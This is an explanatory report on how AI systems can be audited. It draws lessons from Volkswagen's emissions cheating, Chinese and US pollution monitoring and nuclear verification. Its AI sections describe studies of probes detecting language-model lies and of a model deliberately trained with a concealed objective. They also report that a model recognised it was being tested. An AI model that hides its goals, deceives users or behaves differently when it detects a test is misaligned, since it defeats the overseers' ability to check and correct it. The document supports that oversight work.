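When inspectors cannot examine everything, they take a sample. Suppose a fault occurs in a fraction *f* of cases, and an inspector examines *n* cases chosen at random. Each case has a probability of 1 − *f* of being clean, so the probability that all of them are clean is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. In every other outcome, the inspector sees the fault at least once:

chance of finding the fault = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

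For a 95% chance, (1 − *f*)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05, which means that *n* equals ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *f*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for a small *f* the logarithm of 1 − *f* is very close to −*f*. The number of checks is therefore about:

*n* ≈ 3 ÷ *f*

The table shows how quickly this grows. It assumes that a check takes five minutes and that an inspector works 1,600 hours a year.

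| Fault occurs in | Checks for a 95% chance of finding it | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 case in 10,000 | 30,000 | About a year and a half for one person |
| 1 case in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | About 156 years for one person |

The check in the last row would take the EU's 36 evaluators more than four years. A fault that rare can still matter, because a service that answers ten million questions a day would produce it about ten times daily.

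An inspector can use the same arithmetic to interpret a clean sample. If *n* random checks find nothing, the inspector can be 95% confident that the fault affects less than about 3 ÷ *n* of cases. To check whether their transcripts were complete, METR's researchers picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Even if they had traced all 100, up to 3% of the messages could have come from agents missing from their files. They concluded that the agents in their files were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity, which is about as much as a sample of 100 can support.

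The formula can also understate the number of checks needed, because it assumes that the inspector recognises every fault on sight. An inspector who misses half the faults needs twice as many checks. The formula applies only if the cases are sampled at random, not chosen by the company.

Automation can help a great deal when software can judge the result. A regulator could automatically send a chatbot three million questions, and if the only issue were whether it refused to answer, software could count the refusals. When judging the result takes expertise, as with the deceptive act that METR's AI assistants played down, automation makes the checks cheaper but less reliable.

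Comparing two groups takes more test cases than spotting a common fault. Suppose an official tries a hiring tool on 100 men and 100 women, and it selects 50 of the men and 45 of the women. The margin of error on that five-point gap is about 14 points either way, so the tool might treat the groups equally or might favour men by almost 20 points. To narrow the margin to five points, the official would need about 760 people in each group.

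### What a look inside adds

An inspector with **black-box access** can send inputs to a model and see only its outputs. An inspector with **white-box access** can also examine the model's weights and its internal activity, which consists of the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next as it processes an input. These numbers sometimes contain information that the final answer leaves out. Inspectors usually ask for more access, which companies usually resist giving.

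Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much the extra access helps an auditor, compared with more data (the number of queries to the model) or more computing power. For each audit, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied how far the probe's access extended into the model, how many queries it had and how large it was, and ran every combination 64 times.

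| | Fairness | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor must find out | How far the model's average predictions differ between two groups | Whether the developer reported the model's real answer or its answer to a different input | Whether a chatbot's reply is a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small models trained on artificial data | 1,500 small models trained on artificial data | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
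| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Size of probe (adjustable numbers) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

For fairness, data and computing power mattered most. A larger probe cut the average error in the estimated gap by 2 to 10 percentage points, and for the larger probes, more queries cut it by 4 to 10 points. Seeing inside the model cut it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can already see.

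The second audit simulates a developer who cheats. When the auditor submits an application, the developer returns the model's answer to a different one, chosen to look plausible. The probe's score is the chance that it rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many queries it had. Seeing the model's raw score, before rounding to yes or no, added 0.08 on average. Seeing the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05, probably because it keeps details of the application that later layers discard. With all of these, the average was still only about 0.7, so even full access left many false answers undetected.

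For lies, the researchers used replies from models that had been told to deceive the user about statements they otherwise judged correctly. They gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instruction to lie. Adding the internal layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 100 replies and one internal layer, the probe scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 replies and no internal layers. With 3,000 replies and one internal layer, it scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

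The probes did much worse on types of lie they had not been trained on, such as a model's claim not to know the answer to a dangerous question. With full access and all the data, their average score was 0.99 on the type of lie used in training and 0.67 on new types. The score for one new type was close to chance. Extra training data often lowered the score on new types, perhaps because the probes had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. This is a serious problem for a regulator, who will rarely have labelled examples of the deception a company's model might attempt.

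Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. The evidence supports that general point but is too thin to justify particular requirements. Two of the three audits used tiny models with five inputs, and the language models were far smaller than today's most capable ones. A better probe might also get more from the same access, so the scores are a lower bound on what an auditor can achieve.

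An earlier experiment tested human auditors on a harder search. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a language model to pursue a concealed goal and challenged four teams of researchers to discover it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, as a customer would, and failed. The result is striking, but it comes from one model and four teams. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, it also doesn't show which of the two a regulator should ask for first.

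Neither kind of access lets an inspector determine the size of a training run, because the finished model does not show how much text the developer trained it on.

### Why companies limit access

Companies' main reasons for refusing access are trade secrets, privacy and security. A model's design and training methods are very valuable to competitors. Training data and usage records can contain personal information. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights has the whole product, so storing copies in more places increases the risk of theft. In its August requests, the Commission asked developers how they prevent such theft.

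Even black-box access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues list research in which people with only a customer's access worked out hidden features of a model, extracted parts of its training data, trained a cheaper model to imitate it, or got around its safeguards.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse access to a government inspector than to a rival or a journalist, because the law can bind the inspector to confidentiality. Security is a concern even with an honest inspector, because someone could steal the material from them. But this is mainly a reason not to let copies leave the building, and inspectors can work on the company's premises. At OpenAI, METR's researchers worked from more than a thousand unredacted transcripts that they could not have published. Their private report to the company quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public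 version. This kind of inspection protects most secrets, but it requires everyone else to trust the inspectors.

A company could also offer something in exchange for keeping its model closed, such as more queries or free computing power. An official checking a hiring tool for fairness should probably accept, since testing it on more applicants would help more than seeing the model's layers. If the official suspects that the company is swapping the answers, the offer would not help, because in that experiment no number of yes-or-no answers did better than a guess.

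## When the audited system differs from the one in use

An audit is useful only if the tested system is the one the public uses. Even if an inspector draws a perfect sample and can see every layer of a model, the results will mislead if customers get a different system. Car regulators had this problem with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them.

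### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Before a carmaker could sell a new diesel model in the United States or Europe, a sample car had to pass a laboratory test. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds and instruments measured the exhaust gases. These included nitrogen oxides, which damage lungs and help form smog. The American limit for them was 0.07 grams per mile. Using the same schedule for every car made the test fair, but it also made the test easy for a car's software to recognise.

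In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads. The engineers put portable instruments in the cars and drove them through cities, on highways and up mountains. They reported in May 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed when tested on rollers in California's laboratory.

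The road measurements showed a large difference but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California retested them and found little improvement. In September 2015, after American regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models, the company admitted that its software detected the laboratory test and fully ran the pollution controls only during it. The EPA said that emissions on the road were up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

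In response, the EU introduced a longer, more realistic laboratory cycle in September 2017 and, more importantly, a compulsory road test. Engineers now drive a new model for 90 to 120 minutes on town, country and motorway roads, with portable instruments attached. Because traffic and weather vary, the EU set the road limit above the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre. The road limit was at first 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams, and fell to 1.43 times, or 114 milligrams, for new models from January 2020. Since September 2020, the European Commission has also been able to test cars already on sale and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

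On-road testing worked because anyone can buy a car and measure the same exhaust gas anywhere. An AI auditor can sometimes similarly use a system as an ordinary customer and compare its answers with those the company gave during the audit.

### How AI audits go out of date or miss the product

Sometimes a company submits one version for testing and releases another. When Meta announced its language model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it cited the model's second place on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies from unnamed chatbots. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which developers could not download. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Meta's announcement did mention that the tested version was experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made this clearer.

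A company can also clean up only what the inspector will look at. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a Reuters investigation of Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. Japanese regulators were using it to look for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they searched for, ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements that came up. The regulators then found fewer scams, although Meta had not started checking advertisers systematically.

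Versions can also differ for good reasons. Anthropic offers one model in two forms. Claude Fable has filters against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos has fewer filters and is for approved users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the company's own tests, notes which form each test used. Testing without the filters is sensible because it shows what the model could do if they failed, but it doesn't show what the public gets. When a filter detects a cybersecurity task, an older model takes over, so Fable 5 performs about as well on such tasks as the older model. Anthropic revised the card two days after publishing it because one set of filters had already changed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, outside evaluators may also receive variants with or without the training that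 makes a model refuse harmful requests, so an official reading their results needs to know which variant they had.

Hosted systems often change after an audit while keeping the same name. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, then withdrew it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that researchers who had tested GPT-4o a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. The same problem arose after xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of minors in December 2025. Regulators in several places acted, but it remains unclear which version made the images and which replaced it.

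Ristea and Mavroudis tested how consistently a model name refers to the same system by sending identical requests to six OpenAI model names over two months in 2026, 11,600 to each. Each reply carried a code that, according to OpenAI, identifies the setup that produced it. The number of different codes per name ranged from 37 to 223. Even the four names that included a date, which researchers generally take to mean a fixed version, returned between 37 and 163. The models' behaviour may have changed less often than the codes, because OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the code covers, and a new one might reflect only a different server. But an auditor cannot use the code to confirm that a system has stayed the same, and OpenAI's newer interface leaves it out.

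An audit can mislead even when the software is identical, because models can recognise tests. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 reports that the model did so at significant rates, and did not always put this recognition into words. Auditors need to know whether recognition changes the model's behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis of the later Mythos 5.2 linked recognition to a choice the model made in 43% of test transcripts. According to the post, the company gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. This criticism is fair, because without that information a reader cannot tell how far to discount a good result. Monitoring after release can help, because it covers behaviour outside the test.

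### Hiding which answers count

A company that knows which cases an auditor will examine can pass by changing very few answers. Take a hiring audit with 200 men and 200 women, in which the gap between their selection rates is one percentage point more than the rules allow. Changing one answer moves a group's rate by 1 ÷ 200, or half a point, so two changes are enough. Godinot and colleagues give the general rule:

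changes needed ≥ (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

The proposed remedy is to let the company know it is being audited but hide which cases the auditor will check. The company and the auditor first agree on a large set of cases. The company runs its system on all of them, stores the answers and sends the auditor a short code that prevents the company from altering them later. The auditor then picks a smaller set at random and fetches only those answers.

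The auditor fetches entries using **private information retrieval**, a cryptographic method of reading a database entry without revealing which one. In simplified form, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the position it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The company's computer multiplies the database by this list without decrypting it, and only the auditor can decrypt the result. Reading an entry from a one-gigabyte database took about 0.12 seconds, so computing time is not a serious obstacle.

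The auditor gets an estimate of the gap and a chance of catching false answers. To catch them, it includes some cases for which it already knows the system's real answer, for example because it put them through the public service as a customer. If the company changes *m* of *n* answers, the auditor has *k* of these known cases, and each has a probability *q* of escaping the company's notice, then:

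chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *q* × *m* ÷ *n*)ᵏ

Godinot and colleagues applied this to three public datasets. They assumed that the company wanted to hide half of its gap, that it would not notice 80% of the known cases, and that the large set was twice the size of the audit. The table shows three of their results with 50 known cases.

| System and groups compared | Answers changed in an ordinary audit | Answers changed with hidden cases | Detection in an ordinary audit | Detection with hidden cases |
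|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting rearrest, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Predicting credit default, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Detecting hate speech, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the cases roughly doubles the chance of detection when that chance is low. In the hate speech example, the chance remains very low because the company has little to change, as the gap is only 0.8 percentage points and one group makes up 8% of the cases. Using more known cases helps more than hiding them. In the rearrest example, 5 known cases give a 21% chance of detection when hidden, while 50 give a 68% chance without being hidden.

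These percentages come from formulas; nobody tried to cheat a real audit. The figures for hidden cases are probably too favourable because they assume the company changes enough answers to erase its whole gap. A company willing to risk failing the audit could change fewer and would be harder to catch. The company also knows the large set and can try to make its answers look fair across all of it. Only the known cases connect those answers to the service customers use, although a cryptographic commitment to the deployed model could strengthen the connection.

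### Checking answers against the truth

An auditor who cannot obtain the system's real answers may still be able to detect manipulation by knowing the correct ones. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who collects examples with known correct answers and keeps them private. The auditor sends the examples to the company, measures how much the replies differ between groups and counts how many are wrong. A company that changes answers to look fair will usually make some correct ones wrong, so an unusually high error rate suggests manipulation.

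The auditor has to decide how many errors to tolerate. The researchers set the threshold at the error rate of the best model they could train for the task. A company whose model makes fewer errors than the threshold allows can use the difference to cheat. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, half of them women, and the auditor tolerates 200 errors. If the company's model makes only 150, the company can change 50 correct answers without raising suspicion. By accepting 50 women whom its model correctly rejected, it would raise the women's selection rate by 10 percentage points.

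In experiments on photographs of celebrities and US census records, companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points with little sign of manipulation in their error rates. When the researchers increased the number of examples from 100 to 5,000, the gap a company could hide fell to zero in only one of four settings, predicting whether a person in a photograph was smiling. Good models rarely get that wrong, so the auditor could set a strict threshold. On the harder tasks, some manipulation remained undetectable no matter how many examples the auditor used.

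The method also requires the auditor to keep its examples and threshold secret, because a company that knows them can always choose answers that look both fair and accurate enough. This is a problem for regulators that want to publish their tests, and it rules out relying on well-known public datasets. The auditor must know the correct answers too, which is possible for smiles and employment records. But an auditor of a hiring tool rarely knows how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

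### Testing which model is answering

Auditors can also test whether a service is running the model they approved. They send the same short questions many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare how often each answer comes up. The result is a probability, or a yes or no at a chosen error rate. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses single-token answers, such as a "random" number. Language models are poor at choosing at random, and the answers they give most often differ from model to model.

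Suppose that, when asked for a number from 1 to 10, the approved model answers 7 in 60% of cases and a cheaper model does so in 30%. In 50 attempts, the approved model will give about 30 sevens and the cheaper one about 15. An auditor who takes 23 or more sevens to indicate the approved model, and fewer to indicate the cheaper one, will misidentify either model less than 2% of the time. The task is much harder if the service sends only one request in five to the cheaper model, because the expected share of sevens then falls only from 60% to 54%. The auditor would need about 1,300 attempts for similar accuracy.

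One concern is that resellers, which offer many companies' models through one interface, may answer some requests with a different model from the one they advertise. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test that first checks for a mismatch, then estimates which model is answering instead and for what share of requests. *One Token Is Enough* cites earlier research that tested services offering Meta's Llama models and found that the models served by a third of them did not match the reference version. The operators may not have meant to deceive anyone, since companies often compress models to run them more cheaply.

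Ristea and Mavroudis cite one such test, which tells 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy after eight questions. A switch in the middle of a conversation is harder to detect, because the new model continues from text that the old one wrote. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) compares the suspect replies with the official model's replies to the same conversation. This method detected 81% of switches for closed models and 90% to 100% for models run locally.

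To run an identity test, a regulator needs a trustworthy reference, so it must keep access to the exact version it audited. Most of these tests are better at telling two models apart than at detecting a small update to one model. If they are too sensitive, normal variation between servers will cause false alarms. Ristea and Mavroudis add that a company that can identify the test questions could adjust a new version to answer them as the old one did, in which case asking more questions would not help. Identity tests are therefore good at catching careless resellers and unannounced updates, but weaker against a company determined to deceive.

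### Choosing a model for its answers

Even if the audited model is the one in use, the developer may have chosen it because it gives a convenient answer. Many models can be equally accurate overall and still give different results for individual people. A lender who wants to justify refusing a particular applicant could train hundreds of reasonable models and keep one that produces a refusal. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this would work.

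They trained between 2,398 and 2,782 models on each of four public datasets, varying the model type, settings and data preparation. They kept only models whose error was within 1% of that of a reference model, which represented an honest developer's choice. They then counted the people for whom at least one remaining model reversed the reference model's decision. The second column of figures shows the results when models also had to pass further accuracy and fairness checks, including the impact ratio that New York City requires for hiring tools.

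| Dataset | Decisions a developer could reverse | With further checks |
|---|---|---|
| US home-equity credit | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Rearrest of defendants | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Income from census data | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| German credit | 48.5% | 35.0% |

Each figure is the chance that a developer could find a suitable model to reverse the decision about one chosen person, which is what matters when that person appeals or sues. No single model would reverse all these decisions. The German figure comes from only 200 people, so it is less certain than the others.

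The same search can change an overall conclusion. In a study of extreme wildfire growth in California, the reference model attributed 32% of the risk to climate change. Equally accurate models gave figures from −11% to 48%, where a negative figure would mean that climate change had reduced the risk. The further checks narrowed the range to between 1% and 32%. A company facing a lawsuit over its emissions would have a reason to prefer the low end.

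Developers can also alter a model's weights directly after training, which can reverse almost any single decision with little effect on accuracy. Chou and colleagues set out which kinds of access would expose each practice, assuming that developers will describe their work vaguely but not fabricate documents or answers:

| What the auditor has | Model edited after training | Model chosen from many |
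|---|---|---|
| Documents and sample outputs | Undetected | Undetected |
| Also the ability to send queries | Undetected | Undetected |
| Also the training data and code | Detected | Undetected |
| Also a search plan filed in advance | Detected | Detected |

An auditor with access to the code and data cannot tell whether a developer chose its model from many, because the chosen model does come from that code and data, and the auditor has no record of the models the developer rejected. Chou and colleagues therefore recommend **pre-registration**, in which a developer files a plan before training that states which models it will try and how it will choose among them. The auditor can then compare the final model with the plan, code and data to tell whether it came from the promised search. Researchers running drug trials already have to fix their statistical analysis in advance in a similar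 way.

Chou and colleagues argue for pre-registration but did not test it. Pre-registration would not help if a developer ran the search privately first and then filed a plan that led to the model it wanted, or if the plan was so broad that almost any model fitted. None of the 54 laws, guidelines and standards they reviewed requires pre-registration, although some researchers do it voluntarily.

Pre-registration suits a single analysis, such as an expert's evidence in court, better than a product that its developer updates every few weeks. For products, Chou and colleagues recommend that companies keep a dated copy of each version. If a rejected applicant complains months later, an official could examine the version used to make the decision instead of the latest one.

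## What automatic instruments changed in pollution and arms control

The audits described so far rely heavily on what the company hands over, and most cover a single moment. Environmental regulators had the same problem with factories and local officials, and many responded by installing instruments that record pollution automatically. Economists have since checked those readings against satellite data. Arms-control negotiators turned to instruments earlier, because rival states would not let inspectors travel freely in their territory.

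### China's air monitors

In the early 2010s, Chinese cities reported their own air quality, and the central government judged city leaders partly on the results. It then switched the monitoring stations to automatic reporting in three waves between 2012 and 2014. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) reports 654 comparisons of readings just before and just after the switch, using the different days on which cities automated. Reported levels of PM10, a common measure of airborne particles, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher.

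Installing an automatic monitor does not make the air dirtier, so the jump in reported pollution shows that the earlier figures were too low. If the automatic readings were right, the earlier figures had missed about a quarter of the pollution. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that residents had been protecting themselves less than they would have with honestly reported figures.

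Automation made pollution readings more trustworthy, but it did not necessarily make cities cleaner. The government scored each city on the average of its stations, so a city could improve its score by cleaning only the air around them. HKUST's *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (2025), a university policy bulletin, describes 121 official documents from 72 cities that set out measures to be taken near the monitors. The bulletin reports that automation reduced pollution more near the stations than further away, and that its effect on whole cities was small and statistically insignificant.

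Some officials tampered with the stations instead. They sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026, *Strategic Capture of Monitors*). In 2016 the central government handed nearly all of its 1,497 stations to six outside firms. It assigned each firm to cities across several provinces and paid the firms itself, so that no city could choose or pay its own monitor.

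The cities found another way to pay their assigned firms, by giving them other contracts. The chance that a city had given its firm such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After such a contract, pollution fell in the station readings but not in the satellite data. The contracts increased only in cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that the contracts undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's improvement in the cities that used them. They did not catch any firm altering a reading, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for the whole pattern.

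### Chimney sensors and a satellite

China also required large polluters to put sensors in their chimneys and publish the readings every hour. In July 2014 it tightened the sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal power stations from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200, or to 50 in the most polluted and populous regions. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the sensor readings with measurements from a NASA satellite. The satellite cannot tell neighbouring chimneys apart, so the comparison used 35 power stations that each accounted for at least half of the coal-fired capacity within 35 kilometres.

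Where the new limit was 200, the sensors recorded a fall of 32.5% and the satellite a fall of 20.8%. Where it was 50, the sensors recorded a fall of 51% and the satellite recorded no change. (These percentages are log points, an approximation that exaggerates large falls, and 51 log points is really about 40%.)

The second comparison uses few plants, and the satellite figure has a margin of error of about 20 points, so emissions may have fallen a little. But if the two measures had matched as well as they did elsewhere, the satellite would have recorded a fall of about 33 points. Some plants may have falsified their data or moved production to dirtier units that had no sensor. Plants had a reason to falsify data because the penalties for doing so had historically been lower than those for breaking the limit. In the strictest regions, plants also tended to report much better compliance after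 a gap of a few weeks in their data.

### Days without a monitor

In the United States, many stations that measure airborne particles run only one day in six, on a calendar the EPA publishes in advance. The EPA chose a fixed cycle because a random one would have cost more to administer. Running a station every day cost about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for one day in six.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days around stations that sample the air one day in six. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap was over 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had been good. Stations that ran every day showed no gap, and the gap disappeared when a one-in-six-day station closed. Nothing in the weather or the economy follows a six-day cycle, so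 this is strong evidence that people were responding to the monitoring schedule.

Local governments seem to have helped reduce pollution on days when the monitor was running. They were 10% more likely on those days to issue a public air-quality warning asking residents to pollute less. Volkswagen's software similarly reduced cars' emissions when it recognised a laboratory test.

Running a monitor every day removes the predictable gaps, but someone can still switch it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, found that a monitor in Jersey City collected 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters of monitors with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

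### Sensors with and without fines

Two trials in Surat, an industrial city in Gujarat, India, separate the effect of having a sensor from the effect of enforcing its readings. The first, reported in *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2020), randomly assigned factories to install chimney sensors earlier or later. By the end, 97% of the early group and none of the later group were sending data to the state regulator. The regulator sent the worst performers weekly messages, then letters, and eventually inspectors.

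Average pollution did not differ between the two groups. About 40% of the later group had also installed sensors by then, which may have hidden a small effect. A more likely explanation for the lack of difference is that the law did not let the regulator punish a factory based on sensor data, so an official still had to visit and take a sample by hand.

The second trial, which ran from 2019 to 2021, tied financial penalties to the sensor readings. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the regulator to create a market in pollution permits, and reported the results in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (2025). All 318 factories in the trial had to install sensors, and the researchers randomly assigned 162 of the factories to the market. Each permit allowed a factory to emit one kilogram of particles, and factories could buy and sell permits. After each period of four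 to six weeks, a factory without enough permits lost 200 rupees of its deposit for every kilogram it was short. Engineers estimated that common equipment could remove a kilogram for 10 to 40 rupees, much less than the fine.

Factories in the market held enough permits 99% of the time, whereas compliance with the ordinary limits had been 66%. They emitted 20% to 30% less than factories outside the market. This result does not isolate the effect of automatic fines, because the market changed several things at once, including the total pollution allowed, which the regulator lowered during the trial.

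The emissions figures also came from the same sensors that determined the fines. In the first trial, readings had correlated well with samples taken by hand, but factories then had less reason to cheat. The market's rule for missing data deserves copying elsewhere. When a sensor sent no data, the regulator filled the gap with an assumed figure that became harsher as more data went missing, so a factory could not save money by unplugging its sensor.

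### The 1963 dispute over inspections

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. Both sides could detect tests in the air or the sea from a distance. They disagreed about underground tests, where the main evidence was a tremor that an earthquake might also have caused.

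Working out what caused a tremor is often harder than detecting it with a seismometer. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake slides two blocks of rock past each other, so they produce different mixtures of waves. *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, an article by Sykes and Evernden from the early 1980s, explains that a simple explosion can produce Rayleigh waves, which roll along the surface, but not Love waves, which shake the ground from side to side. An earthquake produces both. With a small tremor, these waves may be too faint to tell apart.

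Seismologists also had little experience. When experts from both sides first met in Geneva in 1958, only one underground nuclear test had taken place. By 1963 the science had improved, and critics thought the American demand was out of date. But the US government maintained that the Soviet Union could still hide underground tests below five kilotons, according to *Towards a Test Ban*, a March 1963 article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson.

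A simple calculation shows why the number of inspections depended on the instruments. If seismometers left 50 unexplained tremors a year, one of them a secret test, inspectors choosing sites at random would find the test 6% of the time with three visits and 14% with seven. If five of the 50 were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 28% with three visits and 55% with seven. If better seismometers cut the unexplained tremors to ten, three visits would find a single test 30% of the time, more often than seven visits with the old instruments.

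Governments could not calculate how much risk was acceptable, though. Daley argues that three and seven were both political judgements about how much uncertainty each government would accept, and that inspections also created opportunities for spying. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year banned tests everywhere except underground. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, underground testing became routine.

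A treaty banning all tests followed in 1996 but has never taken legal effect. Its monitoring network nevertheless operates around the world, and the underwater part reached full coverage in 2026, according to CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*.

Small nuclear tests are still hard to detect. A state can muffle one by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which weakens the shaking of the surrounding rock. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reported that the United States set off conventional explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to detect low-yield tests. The explosion, in a tunnel, imitated the kind of muffled test that China allegedly conducts in secret, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026).

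### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and fuel plants into weapons. It starts with accounts, much as an auditor would with a warehouse:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that opens the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200, ships 150 and closes with 545 has 5 kilograms unaccounted for. The IAEA treats roughly 8 kilograms as enough to make a bomb, so a 5-kilogram gap would be worrying, but it might be a measurement error. In a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1% error is 80 kilograms, ten times the IAEA's figure, so accounts alone cannot show whether enough plutonium for a bomb is missing.

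Seals and cameras cover part of the gap. Inspectors close a container of measured material with a seal that nobody can open without leaving a mark. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they do not have to measure the contents again. Cameras in storage halls record whether anyone moved a container between visits. When inspectors return, they check the seals, review the images, count items and take their own measurements. Each method covers a weakness in another. The IAEA controls the seals and cameras even though they are in somebody else's building.

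These safeguards work only at places the inspectors know about. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared material, and did some of the work at a site the inspectors visited. The IAEA later gained wider access rights in states that agreed to them. It also began wiping surfaces for microscopic particles, which can reveal past uranium enrichment even after the equipment has gone.

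### How far the comparison fits AI

Instruments helped most when they measured a physical quantity closely tied to the harm, when the monitored party could not control or predict them, and when the readings had consequences. Surat's sensors had no detectable effect until money depended on their readings. Readings from China's stations had consequences from the start, but cities learned to influence them. When factories owned the sensors, as in Surat, the regulator at least had to check their calibration and penalise gaps in the data.

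Large training runs meet part of the first condition, because an inspector can count the chips and meter the power. For this reason, Daley considers computing the easiest part of AI to monitor.

Permitted and forbidden AI work use the same equipment. Under a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run, two separate runs of 6 × 10²⁵ would be legal and a single run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ would not, yet the two legal runs could use the same chips and about as much electricity in total as the illegal one. A company could also use those chips to answer customers' questions. Inspectors can find uranium particles years later, but a chip keeps no trace of last month's calculations, so a later visit will probably not reveal them unless someone recorded the work at the time.

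Material accounting carries over to chips better than to models. An agency could track chips from the factory to the data centre and notice if any went missing. It could not detect the theft of a model's weights this way, because copying them leaves the original in place. Physics roughly fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, but better training methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability, so an AI equivalent of the IAEA's 8-kilogram figure would need regular revision.

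An operator's own logs have the same weakness as the Chinese chimney sensors, because the company being checked produces the data. An electricity meter owned by the grid company could provide a partial independent check, like the satellite. It could reveal a large undeclared cluster, but not what the cluster was computing.

The rule on missing data would transfer more easily. A regulator could count every unrecorded hour as if the whole cluster had been working on its largest training run. For a cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations a second, one missing day would add 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or nearly 9% of a 10²⁶ limit. Twelve missing days would exceed the limit.

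Instruments like these would do little to help monitor the hiring tool. Software can record every applicant and every decision, but a sensor can't measure unfairness, because it is not a physical quantity.

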